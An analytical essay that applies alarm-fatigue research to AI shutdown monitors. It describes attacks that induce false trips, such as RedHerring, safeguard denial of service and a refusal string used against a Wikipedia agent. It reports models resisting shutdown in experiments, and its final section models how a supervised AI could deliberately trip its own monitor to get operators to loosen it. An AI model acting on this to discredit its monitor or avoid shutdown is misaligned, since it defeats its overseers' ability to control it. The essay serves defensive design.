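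People commonly respond to unreliable alarms about as often as the alarms prove true, a pattern called *probability matching*. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, and the rest responded to all of the alarms or to none. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, reported that making the alarms more urgent changed the response rates only modestly.

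Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a bad strategy when the responder can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true and somebody responds to a random quarter of them. That person makes the right decision 62.5% of the time and misses three real dangers in four. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and responding to every alarm would miss no real dangers. If p is the share of alarms that are true, responding to all of them is better than ignoring them all whenever p times the harm from ignoring a real danger exceeds (1 − p) times the harm from a needless response. With p at 1%, this holds if ignoring a real danger does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless response. That is probably true for a shutdown that guards against severe harm. But the responder personally loses sleep and annoys colleagues over needless responses,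 and may never face the real danger.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant and had no way to check whether an alarm was true. When only 10% of alarms were true, students eventually responded to about 16% of all alarms. The averages looked much like probability matching, in which people respond about as often as alarms are true, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all of them. An average response rate may therefore be a poor guide to how the person on call will respond. For the students who ignored alarms, doing so was the best strategy, because the experiment paid the same for avoiding a miss as for avoiding a false response.

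In the second experiment, 80 new students could check an alarm against data that always showed whether it was true. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. They did worse with more reliable alarms, because when 70% were true, they often acted without checking and were right only 82% of the time. In a third experiment, with 60 students, nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference, but a heavier workload in a fourth experiment did.

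All this checking reduced the students' other work. Those whose alarms were mostly unreliable completed about a fifth less of it than similar students who couldn't check. A safety team in that position would stay alert but get less other work done, and its manager might want fewer alarms for that reason alone.

Checking worked well for the students, while Claude Code's testers mostly approved the dangerous command in front of them, but the two groups faced different conditions. The students earned money for each correct decision, their check gave a definite answer, and at least one alarm in ten was real. The testers had to read and understand a command after dozens of harmless ones, with no sign that this one was different. A confirmation step will probably keep people attentive only if it resembles the students' check more than the testers' prompt.

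### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

A monitor's alarm suggests danger, and its silence suggests safety. Researchers call acting on the alarm *compliance* and trusting the silence *reliance*. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who kept a target centered with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 faults but also sounded falsely 32 times, and a fourth had one that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

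Students with a system prone to false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. The first group still responded to 93% of true alarms, so the delay probably came from double-checking. Misses did not slow responses. Students whose alarm usually missed faults responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded, since they knew it would be right.

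False alarms also made people trust the system less when it was silent. Users of the false-alarm-prone system did worse at their joystick task even while the alarm was quiet, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. They could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, because the system never missed a fault. They also detected faults less accurately than students who had no alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and irritating that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable. However, students in the chemical plant experiments kept trusting the alarm's silence however many false alarms they had met, as long as misses were rare.

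For an AI shutdown system, it would be healthy for staff to have some doubt that all is well when no alarm sounds, because that doubt makes them look for what the monitor misses. It is worse if they ignore alarms but still take the absence of one as a sign of safety, and raising the trigger threshold after a run of spurious trips could well lead to this. Everyone notices that false trips become rarer. The miss rate also rises, but people learn of a miss only if someone looks for it or the damage becomes obvious.

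### Nurses and hospital monitors

Hospital staff are exposed to far more monitor alarms than participants in laboratory studies. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours in 2012 and 2013 and recorded 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward required no action.

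Better sensors would have solved only part of the problem, because many of those alarms were accurate but required no action. On the ward, 38.9% accurately reported the patient's condition, but only 1.0% required action. In intensive care, 75.6% were accurate and 12.9% required action.

The researchers then asked whether nurses responded more slowly after a run of useless alarms. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, they counted how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. Responses were slower after 30 to 79 such alarms than after fewer than 30, and slower still after 80 or more. Alarm fatigue would explain this, but so would nurses being busy with difficult patients, and the sample was too small to separate the two explanations.

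*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a larger study by the same group, found that fewer than 1% of alarms required action and that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reported that they still reached a patient within 1.2 minutes when the monitor signaled a potentially lethal heart rhythm, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of the shift. The researchers thought that long-term exposure to useless alarms might matter more than exposure over the last few hours. If they are right, a rest or a change of shift will restore only part of a responder's attention.

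Swedish data suggest that more frequent alarms slow responses only slightly in the short term. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments, two of which averaged an alarm every 30 seconds. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the confirmation of high-severity alarms by one second, as did about five extra an hour for low-severity alarms. Staff can confirm an alarm just by pressing a button, so these times aren't comparable with the minutes that nurses in the American studies took to reach a patient. But in both countries, staff kept responding quickly to the alarms they considered serious.

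### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of U.S. tornado warnings are false alarms. The two most direct studies reached different conclusions about whether people shelter less as a result.

The case for a cry-wolf effect started with casualty data. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings, while holding other factors constant. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. Simmons and Sutter also estimated that the harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer warning times, so forecasters could not save lives simply by accepting more false alarms in exchange for earlier warnings. The study's weakness is that casualty records don't show whether anyone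 ignored a warning.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of a tornado warning how they had responded. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. The researchers estimated that a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of false warnings was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. Yet residents had little idea how often their warnings were false. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. It is unclear how a ratio that people don't perceive could change their behavior. They may absorb it without being able to report it, or some other difference between counties may explain the result, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

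Four years later, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto reported a survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. They found no relationship between the actual share of a county's tornado warnings that were false alarms and whether residents said they had taken action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who worry about tornadoes both notice false alarms and take shelter. 55% said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting on the next warning, which is closer to the checking seen in the laboratory than to indifference.

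The first two studies make a modest effect plausible. The interviews by Trainor and colleagues are probably a better record of behavior than the later surveys because memories were fresh. But even the existence of the effect is in doubt, so designers shouldn't rely on this research for an estimate of its size.

### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when the computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts at the centers that handle cruising aircraft were unnecessary, as were 91% of the low-altitude warnings there, the type the FAA had blocked at Guam. They based the estimate partly on whether controllers responded, so they may have counted some valid alerts as unnecessary because controllers ignored them.

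Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to judge whether each of 497 alerts at five facilities was true, and found that 47% were false. If there were a cry-wolf effect, controllers at facilities with more false alerts should have ignored true ones more often or reacted to them later. They did neither, and aircraft there didn't lose their required separation more often. In many cases the controller had acted before the alert came.

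That early action probably explains much of the difference between controllers and nurses. Controllers watch the same aircraft the computer tracks, so an alert prompts them to look again at something they can already see. The nurses in the American study were often outside the room, and the text message gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so they had to walk there to learn more. The chemical plant experiments changed only access to other evidence, and that was enough to make the cry-wolf effect nearly vanish.

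Controllers' alerts were also true far more often than the hospital ward's, of which only 1% were true. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, the journal version of the study, reports that 28% to 58% of alerts were false across the facilities, so at least about 42% were true at each one. In an earlier laboratory study that Manzey and colleagues describe, Getty and colleagues found mostly quick responses when at least 39% of alarms were true and clearly slower ones at 25%. But students in the joystick experiment slowed down even though 56% of their alarms were true, so these figures don't set a firm boundary. With only five facilities, the researchers could also have missed a small effect, and their result doesn't show that controllers would tolerate any number of false alerts.

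The burden of responding may also matter. A controller who responds to an alarm is doing their main job, keeping aircraft apart, while a nurse often has to leave another patient and a family has to get out of bed and go to the basement. Stopping a frontier training run is more expensive than any of these, so responders at an AI company may face strong pressure to find a reason to consider an alarm false.

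### Responders with hundreds of alarms a day

A reviewer who handles hundreds of flags a day is in roughly the same position as the ward nurses or the Claude Code testers. The testers' results suggest that attention can fall sharply within one session, and the nurses' results suggest that some of the loss carries over to the next. Shorter shifts would help but wouldn't be enough, because even early in their sessions the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six.

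Reducing false alarms until people trust the remainder may be impractical. In the earlier invented example, the monitor flagged nine dangerous sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones out of a million a month. For 40% of its alarms to be true, roughly the level at which people responded quickly in the study by Getty and colleagues, it could flag no more than about 13 harmless sessions. Its false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 75 while it still caught the same nine dangerous sessions. A second automated stage could filter out some of the false alarms. For the alarms that remain, a check that gives a clear answer in seconds would probably keep people more attentive than an instruction to be careful.

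An attacker gains less than expected by adding alarms to such a stream. If reviewers already miss most of what matters, the attacker can hide among the ordinary false alarms. Extra alarms would be more useful for overloading the reviewers, since workload did weaken the students' habit of checking.

### Responders with a few alarms a year

OpenAI's highest-priority alert is presumably much rarer than the flags its automated investigators handle. People who receive only a few alarms a year can't tire of them within a shift, so the nurses' two-hour effect and the testers' decline over 50 prompts don't directly apply to them. Tornado warnings are the closest match. The counties in the survey by Lim and colleagues averaged between two and three warnings a year, and about 87% of those were false. Because the tornado studies conflict, it is uncertain how people responding to OpenAI's alert would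 behave.

With so few alarms, each one has a large effect on the system's reputation. If 30% of a monitor's alarms are true, there is still a 24% chance that the first four will all be false, and by then the staff may have concluded that the monitor never works. A designer can prepare them by telling them how many false alarms to expect. Staff also get little practice responding when alarms are rare, which is one reason to send them occasional test alarms.

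Hospital nurses who took ten minutes to respond to most alarms went almost immediately to a patient whose monitor signaled a potentially lethal rhythm. People can apparently keep trusting a serious alarm despite many false ones if they can tell it apart from the rest. AI companies should therefore give the alert that can stop a system its own name and channel, and not use it for lesser problems to get a faster response.

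Someone trying to discredit an alert that rarely fires would need to induce only two or three false trips to change its whole record. But a team that sees three alarms in a year has time to investigate each one.

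## False trips caused by outsiders

An outsider can cause a trip only through an input that the shutdown responds to, so a designer can assess the threat by checking those inputs one at a time. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, advises businesses that review code with AI to find out what the tool inspects, where it sits in the decision chain and what happens when it refuses to respond. A designer needs the same facts about a shutdown's monitor. For each input, the designer should also ask who outside the company can influence it, how much money or effort that would take and whether anyone would notice.

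### Assessing a shutdown input by input

Suppose a company sells access to a coding agent that browses the web and installs outside software. A monitor reads everything the agent reads and does, and stops the session if it finds strong evidence of danger. Staff can also stop agents with a digitally signed command, and all agents stop if they lose contact with the monitor. An assessment of this invented system might look like this:

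| Input that can cause a stop | Outsiders who can influence it | Cost to them | Would the company notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and shared documents | Anyone who can publish or edit one | Very low | Only if it checks what the agent read before each trip |
| Customers' requests | Any customer | Low | Probably, since each request belongs to an account |
| Software packages and tool results | The supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems | Moderate to high | Perhaps not for some time, because engineers trust the supplier |
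| Contact with the monitor | Anyone who can overload it | Moderate | Yes, but the attack may look like an ordinary outage |
| Signed stop commands | Someone who has stolen the signing key | High | Yes, if staff compare the commands with their own records |

Web pages deserve the most attention because outsiders can easily influence them and the company might not notice. One page can also stop many agents, so an attacker can cause repeated trips without repeating the work. A customer who keeps causing trips risks losing their account, although a determined attacker can open new ones.

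The difficulty of an attack depends on how hard it is to cause each trip and how many trips it would take to change what operators do. An attacker who overloads the monitor stops every customer's agents at once, so a few trips might be enough, as they were with China's stock-market circuit breaker.

The assessment will differ for other systems. When OpenAI resumed training its most powerful models in October without an internet connection, it removed most of the ways an outsider could affect those runs through web pages. The table also leaves out attackers who break into the shutdown system's own controllers, as the Triton malware attackers did at an industrial plant.

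The designer also has to distinguish induced trips from successful attacks on the agent. If a web page causes the agent to try to steal data, the danger is real and the monitor should stop the agent. The trip is spurious if the agent ignores the page but the monitor reacts to the suspicious text. Operators could easily confuse the two cases because the same page appears in the log in both.

### Laboratory tests of false flags

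Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested an attack designed to make people distrust a detector. In the scenario, a website uses a classifier to label posts. A detector checks whether posts have been altered to fool the classifier and sends suspicious ones to a human moderator. An ordinary attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel a post. RedHerring instead adds words that make the detector report an attack while the classifier still gives the right label. The moderator sees a warning next to a correct label and may conclude that the detector is broken. The company might then pay for a new detector or abandon detectors entirely, which would be the third link of the attack on a shutdown.

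Rusert tried this on four collections of news stories and film reviews, with three detectors. Average detection accuracy fell by 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the collection and the detector. In one of the worst cases, a detector that had flagged about 14% of unaltered film reviews flagged 91% of them after the attack. The classifiers became slightly more accurate on average, because the attack rejected any added word that would have made them fail.

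The attacker in these tests could send texts to both the classifier and the detector and see their confidence scores. Outsiders rarely have that kind of access to a shutdown's monitor, and a designer can deny it to them by not revealing the monitor's scores. Also, the classifiers were small language models from around 2019, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the same method would work against a large model reviewing an agent's actions.

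Three people then judged 120 texts, seeing both the classifier's label and the detector's verdict. By majority vote, they agreed with the detector on 87% of untouched texts and 41% of RedHerring texts. They agreed with it on 67% of texts altered to attack the classifier, so they rejected many correct warnings even without RedHerring. The test supports the idea that RedHerring makes a detector look wrong in individual cases, but it doesn't show how people would treat the detector's next warning after seeing many such cases.

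A simple defense worked fairly well. Ordinary attacks tend to make the classifier less confident, while RedHerring is designed not to, so Rusert had the system discount the detector's warning when the classifier was very confident. On the news stories, this raised one detector's average accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but the share of ordinary attacks it caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%, more than tripling its miss rate. An attacker who provokes a company into adopting such a check has therefore already made the detector slightly worse at catching ordinary attacks. Retraining helped much less. When Rusert trained a detector on RedHerring examples and attacked it again, its accuracy stayed below 17%.

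These flags are only partly false, because the detector correctly detected tampering and misclassified only its purpose. A moderator who blames such a flag on a faulty detector throws away evidence of an adversary. People who review shutdown alarms should therefore be able to record that there was no danger but that someone seems to have triggered the alarm on purpose.

Other researchers have studied attacks that deny people service by making safeguards block harmless requests. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) compares attackers with four levels of access. Some could insert text into the template that a user's software attaches to every request, with or without knowing the safeguard's internal workings. Others could corrupt the data used to fine-tune the model, with or without a hidden phrase that triggered the refusals. An attacker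 who knew the internals of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, could block more than 97% of requests with about 30 characters of text. Twenty corrupted training examples made a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of harmless requests.

All four attackers needed considerable access. Someone who can rewrite the configuration files on a user's computer, for example, can do plenty of harm without attacking the safeguard. By August 2026, however, Shi, Zhou and colleagues had developed an attack that didn't require access to the user's computer (*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, 2026). The attacker alters harmless pictures too slightly for people to notice, then posts them publicly. When a user includes one in a request, the safeguard rejects the request. The attack succeeded up to 84% of the time across four safeguards, even though the attacker didn't know what users would write alongside the pictures.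 It could also steer the safeguard toward a particular accusation, such as violence.

This would put pictures in the same row of the table as web pages, since anyone can post one and a person looking at it would see nothing wrong. The attacker still needs the safeguard's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some safeguards have public weights, including a version of Llama Guard that checks images. A company that uses a public model as its monitor therefore lets attackers practice on an exact copy. Keeping the monitor private gives them less information.

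Neither Rusert nor Zhang and colleagues measured whether operators abandoned a detector. Shi and colleagues mention that their attack might frustrate users into disabling safety mechanisms. All three studies are good evidence for the first link of the attack, that outsiders can cause false flags, but the evidence for the third link comes from industry and from Claude Code.

### Deliberate attempts to stop AI systems

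People have also stopped AI systems on purpose outside the laboratory. Anthropic published a string of characters that made its Claude models refuse to continue, so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette explains that an attacker could stop Claude by getting the string into a user's message, a retrieved document, a tool's output or a shared chat. If the string stayed in the conversation history, Claude would keep refusing until someone removed it.

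In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor used the string against TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Claude that had been writing articles in breach of the site's rules. The agent stopped responding, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. A few days later another editor tried the string again and the agent carried on. An editor then found evidence in public records of the agent's code that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Gizmodo reported that the kill switch had not worked, which seems to be true only of the second attempt.

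In its own account of the first attempt, *The Refusal String Attack*, the agent wrote that every scheduled session ended as soon as it fetched the agent's Wikipedia talk page, where the editor had left the string (clawtom, 2026). The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy and no ordinary errors. This suggested that the agent was doing something wrong, so the operator first took away its Wikipedia task. The sessions kept ending, and it took twelve hours to find the cause. The eventual fix was a filter that replaces the string before the model can read it.

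If this account is accurate, someone with only a Wikipedia account caused repeated stops, the people affected misunderstood them for hours, and the operator then made the agent immune to that trigger. This is close to the first three links of the attack. However, the editors wanted to stop an agent that was breaking their rules, not to make its operator distrust the stops. The operator also blamed the agent at first, whereas the second link requires operators to blame the safeguard.

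The filter did not reduce safety because the string was only a test signal. Frichette reports that Anthropic had removed this weakness by May 2026. Few of a real monitor's triggers are only test signals. Text about stealing passwords may come from a harmless security manual or from an agent that is stealing passwords, so a filter that removed such text would suppress true alarms along with false ones.

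Criminals have tried something similar against AI security scanners. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware that begins with a comment, which computers skip when they run the program. The comment contains text that appears designed to make an AI scanner refuse to analyze the file. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* notes that such a sample is meant to prevent the scanner from giving any verdict, rather than to make it rate the file as safe.

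What the criminals gain depends on how the company's software handles a file the AI scanner hasn't judged. If the software lets the file through, the malware gets past the AI scanner, though conventional scanning can still catch it. If the software blocks the file, the malware fails, but someone could add the same text to harmless files to get those blocked too. *From Shield to Target*, a 2026 study of safeguards for AI agents, found that a safeguard that fails open when it runs out of resources similarly lets unsafe actions through.

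Frichette points out that a malicious customer of an AI service could also have put the string into their own sessions to make a Claude-based tool refuse to check whether they were following the rules. As with the spyware, this would be evasion, not an attempt to discredit the safeguard.

### Forging a danger signal or suppressing one

An attacker can defeat an automated shutdown by forging danger signals until operators bypass it, or by suppressing the signal of a real danger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, compare the two in a military setting. They ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two speculative ideas are a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, and a mechanism that locks important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centers, if the United States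 strikes first. A rival could defeat the weapon by hiding its own attack, and could abuse the locking mechanism by faking evidence of an American strike.

Forging a signal is probably harder than suppressing it when the signal is an authenticated message. Jamming may be enough to suppress the message, but a forger has to produce one that passes the authenticity check, perhaps by corrupting the sensor that sends it. Patell and Guest think forging may be easier than perfect suppression when a system relies on physical sensors that pick up radar, ground vibrations or emissions. One convincing imitation could set off the sensor, but someone hiding a real event has to conceal every trace the sensor would detect.

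A monitor that reads an agent's activity is more like the physical sensor, because anyone whose text reaches the agent can supply something suspicious without a key or password. A signed stop command is like the authenticated message, so an outsider would find it much easier to block than to fake.

If a system fails closed, as OpenAI's Control Room does, an attacker can cause stops by blocking the monitor. Overloading the system could halt research without any forged evidence, so its designer should protect the monitor and its connections against overload at least as carefully as they protect the monitor's judgment against deception.

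Simple conditions are also harder to fake than complicated ones. Patell and Guest observe that a weapon restricted to certain areas only has to determine where it is, while one that fires only in self-defense has to determine whether an attack has taken place. Similarly, a shutdown could trip when an agent connects to a computer that isn't on an approved list. An outsider would have to get the agent to make such a connection to trip it, whereas suspicious text alone might trip a monitor that looks for signs of planned theft. But the simple rule would miss a theft carried out through an approved computer.

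The evidence needed for a trip should be harder to forge when the trip would have more serious consequences. Patell and Guest argue that the more damaging an automatic punishment would be, the more certain a country would want to be that an adversary couldn't manipulate the trigger. Similarly, a company might let text from a web page end one agent's session, but it should want evidence that outsiders can't easily produce before it stops a whole training run.

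### Burglar alarms and the 1973 war

Burglars have long used false alarms to make people distrust a safeguard, which neither the Wikipedia editors nor the spyware's developers were trying to do. In his textbook *Security Engineering*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson describes how a burglar sets off an alarm repeatedly until the guards stop responding, then breaks in.

AI companies can investigate false alarms more easily than those guards could. A guard who finds nobody at the fence may have no way to tell whether a burglar or the wind set off the alarm. An AI company can record everything the agent read before each alarm, and a document or account that keeps turning up may be causing the false alarms. These records don't help if nobody looks at them because everyone already assumes the monitor is faulty.

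The best-known military example is the war of October 1973. Egypt repeatedly mobilized and exercised its forces near the Suez Canal that year. Israel raised its readiness in the spring, at considerable expense, but no attack came. In the autumn, Egypt assembled its forces under cover of another exercise. Israeli military intelligence considered war unlikely until shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6.

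Historians disagree about how much the exercises contributed. Some think the exercises wore down Israel's willingness to respond, as Egypt intended. Others, including Uri Bar-Joseph, put more weight on the intelligence leadership's firm belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons able to strike deep inside Israel. Leaders who believed this might have dismissed the October warnings even without the earlier exercises. Historians also dispute whether the spring mobilization was a bluff or preparation for an attack that Egypt postponed.

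If Egypt really was preparing to attack in the spring, Israel's alert was a reasonable response, but it looked false because no attack came. A shutdown that stops an agent before it does any harm can also look like a false alarm. Israel's head of military intelligence had said during the spring alert that war was unlikely, and he appeared to have been right, so people gave more weight to his mistaken judgment in October. An induced trip could likewise lend credibility to people in a company who have been arguing that the shutdown is too sensitive.

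### How LOCKSS made false alarms hard to cause

LOCKSS, the library archive that the Nuisance adversary comes from, has defenses against attackers who want to cause false alarms. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) simulated 1,000 computers that each held a copy of the same journal. About every three months, each computer invited 20 others to vote on whether its copy matched theirs. If nearly all agreed, it kept its copy, and if nearly all disagreed, it fetched a repair. If more than three voters were on each side, it raised an alarm to ask for human help, because random damage seldom produces such a split. Even when the simulation gave every computer undetected damage once every five years, far more often than in the real system, the average computer raised a false alarm only about once in 120 years.

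To cause a split vote, an attacker had to get more than three corrupted computers into the same poll. LOCKSS made this slow in several ways:

- Each computer decided for itself when to hold a poll and whom to invite, so the attacker had to wait for an invitation.
- The attacker's computers had to perform costly calculations and vote honestly in other polls to remain eligible for invitations.
- Computers regularly added partners chosen by their own operators, which made it harder for the attacker's computers to fill the list of possible voters.

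In the simulation, an attacker who controlled only a few computers needed about six months to cause the first false alarm, however much computing power the attacker had. Some of these attacks caused no alarm within three years. An attacker who controlled many computers caused one quickly. Maniatis and colleagues considered this appropriate because people ought to find out about a takeover that large. An alarm also exposed the attacker, since staff would compare the copies and then repair or block the computers that had voted for a bad one.

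The simulation measured the time to the first alarm anywhere in the system. An attacker trying to discredit the alarms at a particular library would presumably need much longer. But LOCKSS could work slowly because its purpose was to prevent documents from changing over decades, whereas an AI shutdown system may have only minutes to act. If that system limited the number of trips per day, an attacker could reach the limit with false trips and then do something dangerous.

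A better way to borrow from LOCKSS is to limit what any one outsider can affect. When a customer's request contains suspicious text, the company in the invented example could stop only that customer's sessions, and require evidence from the agent's own actions before stopping anyone else's. A customer who wanted to disrupt the whole service would then need many accounts, and the company could make those harder to get by verifying customers' identities. The trigger threshold for dangerous actions by the agent would not change.

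## False trips caused by the AI under supervision

An AI doesn't need a web page or a customer account to set off its own monitor, because the monitor already examines what it does. It would have a reason to induce trips if it expected them to make operators loosen the shutdown. Nobody appears to have documented an AI doing this, so the case for guarding against it rests mainly on an argument about incentives. (To say that an AI wants or expects something means here only that it acts as if it did.)

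### The argument and its weak points

An AI has an incentive to discredit its shutdown with false trips if four things are true:

1. It has aims that outlast one stop.
2. It can cause trips that look like faults in the monitor.
3. It expects operators to respond by loosening the shutdown.
4. The later freedom is worth the stops and the scrutiny.

The usual reason for expecting lasting aims is that an AI can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an AI may have several goals at once, and that respect for people's wishes could outweigh the goals that favor staying on. Thorstad also argues that a person who asks an AI to stop has probably noticed something wrong, so an AI that cares about the outcome should become less confident about continuing.

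The argument about evidence doesn't apply to induced trips, because an AI that set off the alarm itself learns nothing from it. The point about respect still applies, since an AI that respected its operators' wishes wouldn't mislead them about their monitor. The threat therefore comes from models whose training produced too little of that respect, or none.

Experiments in which models resist shutdown are weak evidence of lasting aims. In one that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in none. Grok 4 still avoided it in 72% of runs, and this fell to 2% only when the instruction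 gave shutdown priority over everything else. A Google DeepMind team found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the team explained how they should shut themselves down. The models were probably just trying to finish the problems. An AI with only that aim would have no reason to cause a false trip, since the shutdown would end its task.

The argument applies better to long-running agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for days and a monitor that can pause its session. The user can let the model continue if they decide the alarm was false. Such an agent could be paused several times and then finish the same task under a looser monitor, so it would need only a task that can continue after a pause. If a trip ended the session permanently, the AI would need a goal that it shares with other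 copies or successors, which is a much stronger assumption.

Ordinary false alarms would make induced trips somewhat harder to notice. Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, a session with 250 checked actions has one false block on average, and one or two more would hardly stand out. An AI's written reasoning might reveal that it caused a trip deliberately, but designers can't rely on this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

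How easily the AI can set off the monitor also depends on the monitor's input. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude attempts, but none of Claude's own prose. Anthropic withheld the prose so that Claude couldn't talk the classifier into approving something, but this also prevents Claude from tripping the classifier just by writing something alarming. Claude would have to attempt an action that looks dangerous, which is harder to pass off as the monitor's mistake.

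There is some evidence that operators loosen a monitor that interrupts too much. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned them to interrupt less, which it says did not weaken them. A model that had read this could reasonably expect false trips to lead to retuning. But operators may also blame the AI. When the same model kept looking for ways around its restrictions, OpenAI withdrew it from internal use, trained it further and added monitoring. The operator of TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia's editors stopped, also suspected the agent first. An AI would therefore have to trip the monitor with behavior that looks innocent enough for people to blame the monitor, and a mistake could get the AI retrained.

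### When inducing trips would pay

Whether the later freedom is worth the trouble depends on several quantities. Let p be the increase in the chance of a useful bypass that the trips bring about, and V the value of that bypass to the AI. Let n be the number of trips, c what each one costs the AI, q the chance that someone discovers the plan and D what discovery would cost. Inducing trips pays if

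pV > nc + qD

Only the increase in the chance of a bypass counts, because operators might loosen a badly tuned monitor anyway.

In an invented example, the AI measures everything in days of undisturbed work. A bypass is worth 1,000 days. The AI expects 20 trips, at two days each, to raise the chance of a bypass by 20 percentage points. It puts the chance of discovery at 30% and the cost of discovery, perhaps through retraining, at 400 days. The expected gain is 200 days and the expected cost is 40 + 120 = 160, so inducing trips pays. A designer could reverse the result by changing any one of the terms:

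| Term | In the example | No longer pays if | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of a bypass (p) | 20 points | below 16 points | A review before anyone loosens the shutdown |
| Value of the bypass (V) | 1,000 days | below 800 days | Narrow exemptions that expire |
| Cost of each trip (c) | 2 days | above 4 days | Longer stops after every trip |
| Chance of discovery (q) | 30% | above 40% | More investigation of trips |
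| Cost of discovery (D) | 400 days | above 533 days | A harsher response to a proven case |

The chance of a bypass is probably the easiest term to change. A review takes no work until somebody proposes to loosen the shutdown, and if it blocked half of the bypasses that induced trips would otherwise cause, the AI's expected gain would fall to 100 days. The reviewer could start by running the monitor on recordings of harmless sessions from before the trips began. If it still passes them, the monitor hasn't become faulty, and the AI or its work has changed. Expiry dates are also easy to add, but they do little against an AI that needs only an hour of freedom. Longer stops are the worst choice, since they also delay everyone whose harmless work sets off the monitor.

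Designers can also make people less likely to bypass a safeguard by making false stops less disruptive. A delay that operators find intolerable may have little effect on the AI, and the attack depends on that difference. When Claude Code blocks an action by mistake, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, so the block usually leads to only one retry, and few engineers would remove a safeguard over that.

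Nobody can measure these quantities for a real AI, and they affect one another. For instance, more trips make both a bypass and discovery more likely. Still, the inequality shows whether each design choice strengthens or weakens the AI's incentive to cause false trips. It also shows that the AI's patience matters, because the AI faces the drawbacks before it benefits from the bypass.

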